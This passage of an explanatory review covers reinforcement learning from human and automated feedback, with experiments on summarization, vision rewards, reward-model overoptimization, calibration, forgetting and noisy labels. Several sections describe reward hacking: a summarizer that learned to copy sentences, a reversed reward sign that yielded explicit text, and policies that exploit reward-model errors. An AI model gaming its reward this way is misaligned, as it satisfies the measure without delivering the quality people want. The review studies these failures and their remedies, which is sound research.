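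The researchers also tried replacing the raters with a classifier trained to recognize favourable Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier in 77% of cases. Judging whether a product review is positive evidently differs from judging whether a story is happy, so a reward model from a similar-sounding task may transfer poorly.

Summarization took much more feedback, with 60,000 human choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles. The researchers kept collecting choices as the policy changed. The table shows how often raters preferred the model trained on human choices to each alternative.

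| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| SFT, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row is a clue that the model had learned to copy. In its Reddit summaries, 71% of the sentences were copied whole, and in its news summaries, 98% were. It rarely copied the first words of posts that began with a greeting, which would be useless in a summary. But the original model also avoided them, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognize them.

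Ziegler and colleagues instructed raters to penalize false statements but not copying. The original model sometimes copied, and its copied sentences were accurate, so raters chose them and PPO made copying more common. The researchers also suspect that some raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on which of four summaries was best, but agreed with the raters less than half the time. Because raters had to keep up with the changing policy, the researchers often found poor work only after it had affected training.

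Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model. The copying model scored lower than the SFT model on both datasets on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so a developer who used only ROUGE would have picked the less accurate model.

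A coding mistake during the project reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy closely followed the reversed reward. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the starting passage.

### Closer supervision of raters

Several of the same researchers tried again the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the raters' work between rounds of model training. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons in one sample, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

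The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter version's advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

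Starting from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have done more than the raters' training to keep these models from turning into copiers. In the 2019 experiment, a policy that started from SFT copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences. These models were also larger, which may have helped too.

Ratings of simple extracts are better evidence that supervision changed the raters' judgements. In 2019, raters preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple extracts of Reddit posts were rated poorly, although the summaries also had a shorter length limit, which may explain some of the change.

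For news articles, raters still gave the first three sentences the highest score, 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for human-written summaries. A review of 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the opening sentences found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters' preference seems reasonable in these cases, so a model that copies from news articles isn't necessarily exploiting careless raters.

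The feedback models also transferred from Reddit posts to news without further training. The table gives raters' average scores for news summaries.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit posts | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| SFT and human feedback on Reddit posts | 4.86 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news articles | – | 5.40 |

Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts made little difference to the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one, while human feedback improved both. The models trained with human feedback came close to the model trained on news, even though their summaries were much shorter. The reward model also transferred to news, with the larger version agreeing with raters on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). This suggests that people's idea of a good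 summary is similar for the two kinds of text, even though the Reddit posts are mostly about relationships.

The study can't show whether comparisons were the best use of the raters' time. The data took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people spend the same time writing good summaries for SFT. Some later summarization experiments, including one by Swamy and colleagues, avoided the cost of human evaluation by using a language model as the judge.

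### Vision models and task metrics

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, applied reinforcement learning to four image tasks without human ratings of outputs. They first trained each model on labelled examples, then tuned it with REINFORCE, using one sample per image for the update and another as the baseline. For captioning, they used seven other samples as the baseline. They found no need for a KL penalty.

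In object detection, a model draws boxes around objects and names them. People had already drawn the correct boxes for the training images, so a program could score any prediction. A rater who compared two predictions with the correct boxes would add as little as one who picked which of two forecasts was closer to the actual outcome.

SFT uses the same labels but doesn't optimize what the user wants. The model writes each box as a series of numbers, and SFT maximizes the probability of the exact numbers, so it treats an edge that is slightly off as just as wrong as one on the other side of the picture. Detection metrics divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, so a small shift barely changes the score. They also count missed and duplicate objects. These counts have no useful derivative, but REINFORCE can optimize them without one.

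Some metrics apply to a whole dataset, so the researchers wrote similar rewards for single images. For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or background region, the reward adds up the overlap scores of the correctly matched regions and subtracts 0.3 for each predicted region that matches nothing. If two regions match with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6 and a third matches nothing, the reward is 1.1. Without the third region, it would be 1.4.

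The standard segmentation score rose from 43.1 to 46.1, slightly above the 45.8 of an untuned model that used images of much higher resolution. For detection, the main score rose from 39.2 to 54.3. Another version, tuned to miss fewer objects, raised recall from 54.4% to 68.4%. The main detection score rose so much partly because the starting model lacked the usual adjustments for this type of detector. An earlier detector with these adjustments and an image encoder of the same size scored 47.1. The tuned model also learned its confidence scores for each box through ordinary supervised training, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gain.

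For colorization, which adds colour to grey photographs, the reward multiplies the share of vividly coloured pixels by a measure of how varied the hues are. The reward rose from 0.41 to 1.79 after only 1,000 training steps, and the example pictures are clearly more colourful. But it doesn't measure whether the colours are right, so swapping the hues of grass and sky would leave it unchanged. Human judgements could help here, but the study doesn't report any.

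Captioning has a similar gap. Tuning raised a smaller model's CIDEr score from 120.0 to 134.5 and a larger model's from 121.7 to 138.7. CIDEr measures a caption's overlap with several human-written captions, but readers may care about other qualities. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, scores from ROUGE, another overlap metric, matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

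Pinto and colleagues hoped that human feedback would later be used for tasks that are harder to specify. Researchers have since applied preference tuning to outputs other than text, but not always with human raters. For example, *NaturalFlow* (2026) uses DPO on pairs of spoken translations to reduce disruptive pauses, and describes the method as well suited to large amounts of AI-generated feedback.

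### The experiments side by side

The gains below are on different metrics, so they can't be ranked against each other. Where a study didn't compare its method directly with SFT on the same task, the table gives the closest comparison available.

| Task | Source of reward | Amount of feedback | Gain over SFT | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating talks, 2018 | Reward model trained on scores from 1 to 5 | 800 translations, 16 raters | BLEU 27.0 → 28.1 over a general translator | Much smaller gain than SFT on translated talks |
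| Translating into Hindi, 2026 | Old corrections | 24,000 corrections | 13.1 points more segments passed all checks | Accuracy fell |
| Translation with NLLB, 2026 | Automatic quality estimates | No new ratings | Competitive with SFT on some languages | Smaller gains where the model was already good |
| Happy story continuations, 2019 | Reward model trained on human choices | 5,000 choices | Preferred 88% of the time to a model fine-tuned on books | A reversed sign produced explicit text |
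| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reward model trained on human choices | 60,000 choices | Preferred 97% of the time | The model mostly copied sentences |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Reward model trained on human choices | 64,832 comparisons | 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 43% for a larger SFT model | Length explained part of the gain |
| Object detection, 2023 | Formula using labelled boxes | No new ratings | Main score 39.2 → 54.3 | Weak starting model |
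| Segmentation, 2023 | Formula using labelled regions | No new ratings | Main score 43.1 → 46.1 | No major problem reported |
| Colorization, 2023 | Formula for vivid and varied colour | No ratings | Reward 0.41 → 1.79 | The reward ignored whether colours were right |
| Image captions, 2023 | Overlap with human captions | No new ratings | CIDEr 120.0 → 134.5 | No human check of the gain |

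## What goes wrong when the feedback is narrow

Narrow feedback covers only some inputs, only some outputs or only one aspect of quality. JD.com's experts, for example, supplied very few preference pairs for fashion. Training a reward model on captions of 5 to 15 words provides no evidence about captions of 60 words. The raters for the summarizer that learned to copy were told to penalize false statements but not copying. Training can still change a model's behaviour in areas the feedback doesn't cover, and the feedback can't correct changes for the worse there.

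### How overoptimization happens

Suppose curators compare captions of 5 to 15 words and usually prefer the longer one because it names more of what the photograph shows. The reward model learns to score longer captions higher, which matches the curators' usual preference within that range. The policy then starts writing captions of 60 words, and the reward model keeps scoring longer captions higher even after readers stop finding the extra words useful.

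*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. People would have had to rate new outputs at every stage of training, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

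They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The alternative was PPO without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

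The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. That is at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$:

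| Outputs generated | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 16 outputs to 147 adds little, and going far beyond 147 loses a third of the gain. With a less robust reward model ($b = 0.5$), the gain would peak at about six outputs and be half as large.

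The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 7.4$, and the whole gain is lost by a divergence of about 55. PPO generally needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, as with the 60-word captions. Random errors in the scores can't explain it. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then half of any rise in the score is real, so quality grows more slowly than the score but never declines.

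Training the policy directly on preference pairs doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for overoptimization in PPO to DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. It also found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

### How much feedback moves the peak

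Larger reward models delay the decline. In the PPO experiments, $b$ shrank steadily as the reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed, so the peak came later and was higher. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The threshold comes from a very broad set of written instructions, and a task with a few relevant features may need less data. Still, JD.com's 4,532 pairs are only about twice that threshold.

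Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on what a set of comparisons can achieve. If true quality varies between outputs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of possible outputs that suit a given input. With 3,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise the ceiling and may lead to overoptimization. Increasing the comparisons to 30,000 raises that limit to 11.0 but the ceiling by only 12%. If only one output in a hundred suits a given input, the limit with 3,000 comparisons is 4.1.

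Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and a straight line explained 57%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a policy, so a developer who uses PPO shouldn't treat the KL limit as exact. But the slow growth suggests that, after the first few thousand pairs, comparisons on neglected inputs and outputs may be more useful than extra pairs of the same kind.

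### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and early stopping

If the problem comes from outputs that raters never saw, an obvious remedy is to have them judge the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance, the gain increases by $b\,d \log k$. The gain then peaks at $k$ times the distance and is $k$ times as high there, so four rounds would quadruple the maximum gain. They warn that the gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely.

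Experiments with small models showed a more modest benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tuned a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model in place of raters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, but the gains were small after the third round and some overoptimization remained.

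Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, which suggests that fresh outputs help even when the amount of data stays the same. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

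A cheaper idea is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models give one caption scores of 3, 3 and 0 and give another 1.8 each. The average favours the disputed caption, by 2 to 1.8, while the lowest score favours the other. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are limits of a single formula:

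$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The average runs over the reward models' scores, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. A large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest. With $\beta = 1$, the disputed caption gets 1.0. Another common rule, which subtracts half the variance of the scores from their mean, also gives it 1.0.

The evidence for ensembles is weaker than the evidence for fresh comparisons. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one, though ensembles were more competitive when the reward models were larger. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. Some failures remained because every member shared them. If all three reward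 models learned from short captions, all three may prefer a caption of 60 words, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

Early stopping doesn't raise the peak gold score, but it can keep the policy from going past it. The KL penalty had the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reported a consistent result, in which raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but increased the policy's win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

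Gradient regularization, which discourages policies whose training gradients are large, may work better than the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two after tuning the strength of each. Gradient regularization performed best in most cases, especially with weak reward models.

To decide when to stop training, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward. This is easy in forecasting, where the developer can check the policy against held-out outcomes every few hundred steps. For captions, raters would have to judge samples from several stages of training.

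### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty limits how often the policy can produce outputs that the reference model rarely produces, but not how large a mistaken reward can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can therefore be useless when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

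Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ under the reference model is either $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed). A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing rewards of 1,000 in 1% of cases, or rewards of a million in one case out of 100,000. The table shows the KL divergence for each.

| Extreme reward | How often the policy earns it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
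|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, raising the average reward by 10 requires a divergence of about 10 from the reference model, however extreme the rewards that produce the gain. With a heavy tail, the required divergence approaches zero as those rewards become more extreme. The policy can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward while behaving almost exactly like the reference model, without necessarily producing better outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty on divergence does improve true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of that quality.

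The reward models tested seem to have light tails. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal. The tests also included a search for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores don't guarantee good results, though, because a reward model's errors probably aren't independent of quality.

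Outliers in forecasting are mostly harmless in this respect. If the reward is minus the squared error, it can never exceed zero, so no forecast can receive a huge reward by mistake. Outliers can still make training noisy, because an outcome 10 standard deviations from the forecast brings 100 times the penalty of an outcome one standard deviation away and can dominate an update.

A reward with no upper limit is riskier. Suppose a forecaster earns the reciprocal of its absolute error, sales are 100, and its forecasts spread evenly between 90 and 110. One forecast in 10 earns more than 1, one in 100 earns more than 10, and one in 1,000 earns more than 100. This reward has a heavy tail, and missing by 0.01 units earns ten times as much as missing by 0.1, a difference no shop would notice. The reward in *LangTime* uses reciprocals of errors but caps them, and TimeRFT's accuracy reward can't exceed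 1. The rewards that made forecasts overshoot have no upper limit either, but they rise linearly. If the forecasts are normally distributed, such a reward is too, so the KL penalty does limit the overshoot.

Capping the reward is the simplest remedy, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead of KL. Its experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards, because common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary inputs.

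### How rewards narrow a model's probabilities

A reward for the single best answer covers only one aspect of a prediction and leaves out how sure the model should be. Suppose raters label a kind of review neutral 50% of the time, positive 30% and negative 20%, and the SFT model gives exactly these probabilities. Each class earns a reward equal to the share of raters who would agree with it. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

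| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Neutral | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The classifier picks "neutral" in every row and is correct half the time, so its accuracy stays at 50%. But with $\beta = 0.1$ its confidence is 91%, which is 41 points too high. A developer who looks only at accuracy wouldn't notice the overconfidence.

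A forecaster loses its range in the same way. Let demand be normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and let the SFT model sample forecasts from that same distribution. If the reward is minus the squared error, the optimal policy still has a mean of 100, but its variance $s^2$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{2}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 100$, the standard deviation falls from 20 to 6.7. A shop that orders the 80% quantile would then order 105.6 units instead of 116.8. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the order approaches 100 and the safety margin disappears.

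The remedy is a reward that also depends on the stated uncertainty. For a forecaster that produces two independent samples, $f$ and $f'$, such a reward is

$$-|f-y| + \tfrac{1}{2}|f-f'|$$

The second term rewards spread, and the average reward is highest when the forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes. A classifier can use the Brier score, the squared gap between its probabilities and the outcome. Both scores have useful derivatives, so developers can also train on them directly.

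### Calibration in practice

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO for training language models to classify. SFT reduced calibration error to about 7% on commonsense questions and about 4% on content moderation. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average, but it hardly improved calibration and left the models extremely overconfident. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the SFT models gave only an answer, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

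One cause of overconfidence is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance events by choosing a probability between 1% and 99%. The models trained with GRPO had a calibration error of 0.24, and their predictions went to the nearest extreme. Models trained with PPO, RLOO or a version of GRPO without that division all had errors below 0.01.

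The Brier score shows why dividing by the standard deviation matters. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model's sampled predictions are all close to 70%. When the event happens, the reward rises at a rate of 0.6 as the prediction rises. When it doesn't, the reward falls at a rate of 1.4. Weighted by frequency, the upward and downward pushes on the prediction are equal (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4), so it stays at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each push the same size regardless of the outcome. Because 70% of the pushes are upward, the prediction then climbs to 99%. Dropping the division is therefore a simple remedy when outcomes are partly a matter of chance.

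Rewarding a model for calibration doesn't always make it well calibrated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, using a reward that combined correctness with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached a calibration error of 3.1%, though the paper notes that the GRPO runs were only lightly tuned.

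DPO's loss function can also make a model overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that the loss concerns the probability that one output beats another, not the probability that an output is correct, so training can keep raising the chosen output's probability. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a language model asked to check its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives uncertain pairs less weight and reports lower calibration error than both DPO and SFT.

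Calibration doesn't always get worse, though. ClaHF and the method of Kim and colleagues both improved it, and neither simply rewarded the correct class.

### Forgetting inputs that received no feedback

A model uses the same parameters for every input, so training it on food sales also changes its forecasts for fashion. Researchers call a large loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) measured it in ModernBERT, the small language model that Pan's reward models are built on. After six passes of fine-tuning on Quora questions, precision rose by 22% on similar questions but fell by 8% on medical ones. With gentler fine-tuning, precision on the medical questions rose by 4%.

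Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this for both 3-billion-parameter language models and a very small image classifier. They first trained the classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothing, then tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit. At the same accuracy on digits, the classifier tuned with reinforcement learning retained more of its ability to recognize clothing than the one tuned with SFT.

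Suppose the classifier is given a 4 and assigns 60% probability to "4", 5% to each other even digit and 20% to the odd digits combined. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, so the classifier can reach full accuracy by moving the 20% to the even digits in proportion, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. If the SFT data label every even digit "0", the classifier has to move all its probability to "0", which started at 5%, and the divergence is 3.0. Across both training methods, the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71%.

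How much a model forgets depends more on the labels than on the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the model's existing answers, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. For tasks with several acceptable outputs, such as translation, training on the acceptable output the model already gives the highest probability may be a simple way to reduce forgetting.

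By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning should have little advantage when each input has exactly one correct class. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple classifier with several equally correct labels per class. They prove that SFT can cause errors on an old task if the new training data favour some of these labels over others, while reinforcement learning keeps accuracy on the old task perfect. If the data favour none of the labels, the drift that causes those errors disappears on average. Both methods then move the model only towards the correct class, and they differ only in how strongly they push it.

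Less forgetting can also mean slower learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model learned science questions faster with SFT but lost more of its earlier abilities. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. The source of the training examples matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on examples written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model, and on one unfamiliar benchmark it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

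The most direct remedy for forgetting is to mix in old data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined data similar to the model's pretraining data with a KL penalty. With a small penalty, forgetting fell more than sevenfold and the model learned the new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty ten times as large almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning slightly.

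There is less direct evidence for forecasters. *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that repeatedly fine-tuning a forecaster on its newest data carries the same risk, because conditions change and old patterns can return. A retailer can at least check for the problem easily. It has past sales for every product, so it can test whether tuning increased the forecaster's errors on products that received no feedback.

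## What goes wrong when the feedback is noisy

Feedback is noisy when some preference pairs mark the worse output as chosen, and the share of such pairs is called the flip rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a study in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong, and lists similar rates for AI judges and reward models. The cause of these errors affects how much harm they do and whether collecting more labels helps.

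| Source of noise | Example | Do more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A tired rater clicks the wrong button | Yes, but slowly |
| Chance in the outcome | Demand happens to be high, so the worse forecast lands closer | Yes, but slowly |
| Shared bias | Every rater favours longer captions | No |
| Real disagreement | One planner fears waste and another fears shortages | Only if the model knows whose preference each label records |

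### How random flips shrink the signal

Count a choice of output A as +1 and a choice of output B as −1, and let $m$ be the average over careful raters. If a fraction $e$ of the labels flips at random, the average becomes

$$(1-e)\,m - e\,m = (1-2e)\,m$$

If each label is flipped with probability $e$, the better output still wins on average as long as $e$ is below 50%, but its average margin shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. At a flip rate of 30%, only 40% of the margin remains. When raters are closely divided, the labels vary about as much as before. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so equal precision relative to the margin takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

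| Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At a flip rate of 30%, JD.com's 4,532 pairs would be about as informative as 725 clean ones. The loss is greater when most raters prefer the same option, because clean labels would hardly vary. If 90% of careful raters prefer A, a developer facing a 30% flip rate needs about 16 times as many pairs to estimate that share as accurately as with clean labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the factor behind the JD.com estimate, $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate, for a version of DPO. It does so from upper bounds on the error of a simplified policy, so the factor is a rough guide.

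Flipped labels also pull a reward model's scores closer together. If 90% of raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of 2.2. With 30% of labels flipped, only 66% favour A and the difference falls to 0.66, though A still ranks first. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this pattern for a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped, but the average gap between scores shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem until the small score gaps slow reinforcement learning. A model trained on pure noise ranked outputs by length rather than at random.

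### When a perfect rater gives the wrong label

Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A forecast of 100 has a lower expected squared error than a forecast of 110, but 110 is closer whenever demand exceeds 105. A rater who looks up demand and picks the closer forecast will therefore pick the worse one 40% of the time without making a mistake. By the rule above, the developer needs about 26 times as many pairs as with a rater who always picks the better forecast. JD.com's experts probably also picked some forecasts that were closer only by luck.

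Squared error wastes less of the same outcomes. For actual demand $y$, the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors is

$$(110-y)^2 - (100-y)^2 = 20\,(105-y)$$

Suppose a rater compares weekly demand forecasts of 100 and 110 once actual demand is known. The rater's label records only which forecast was closer, while the difference between their squared errors also records by how much. Demand of 60 counts against the forecast of 110 by 900, and demand of 106 counts in its favour by only 20. If the difference averages 100 with a standard deviation of 400, it takes 64 weeks for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Reaching the same level of evidence from the labels alone takes 99 weeks.

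A rater can reduce the noise by comparing average squared errors over several weeks.

| Weeks per judgement | Wrong labels | Judgements needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 26 times |
| 4 | 30.9% | 6.8 times |
| 16 | 15.9% | 2.1 times |
| 64 | 2.3% | 1.1 times |

This saves the rater's time but uses more data. With 16 weeks per judgement, 2.1 judgements use about 34 weeks of sales, while 26 single-week judgements use 26. The table also assumes that demand varies independently from week to week. If a heatwave raises sales for a month, those four weeks provide little more information than one.

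Luck can also distort feedback in other tasks that score an intermediate step by its final result. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes reasoning steps that count as correct because a few of many attempts to continue from them happened to succeed. These steps act like reversed labels and harm training.

### Losses that allow for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss, where $m$ is now the policy's margin in favour of the output marked as chosen. The label-smoothed loss and the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues are

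$$\ell_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

The smoothed loss treats every label as partly wrong. The corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels, so its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

Suppose careful raters would always choose the better output, noise flips 30% of the labels, and the policy already implies an 80% chance that the better output is preferred. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the output marked as chosen, which is the worse output when the label is flipped.

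| Loss | Push, correct label | Push, flipped label | Average push towards the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Smoothed | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Corrected | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.20 |

With clean labels, ordinary DPO would have a push of 0.20, and the corrected loss gives exactly the same push. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels moves the policy back towards 70%, the share of labels that favour the better output. Smoothing moves it further back, to 58%, because it acts like flipping another 30% of the labels. Smoothing may limit overconfidence, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels.

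The correction makes training noisier, because its pushes vary 2.5 times as much as ordinary DPO's in this example. They also never fall below 0.75, even for a pair the policy has fully learned. If the network can memorize a small dataset, training therefore keeps pushing it towards the flipped labels.

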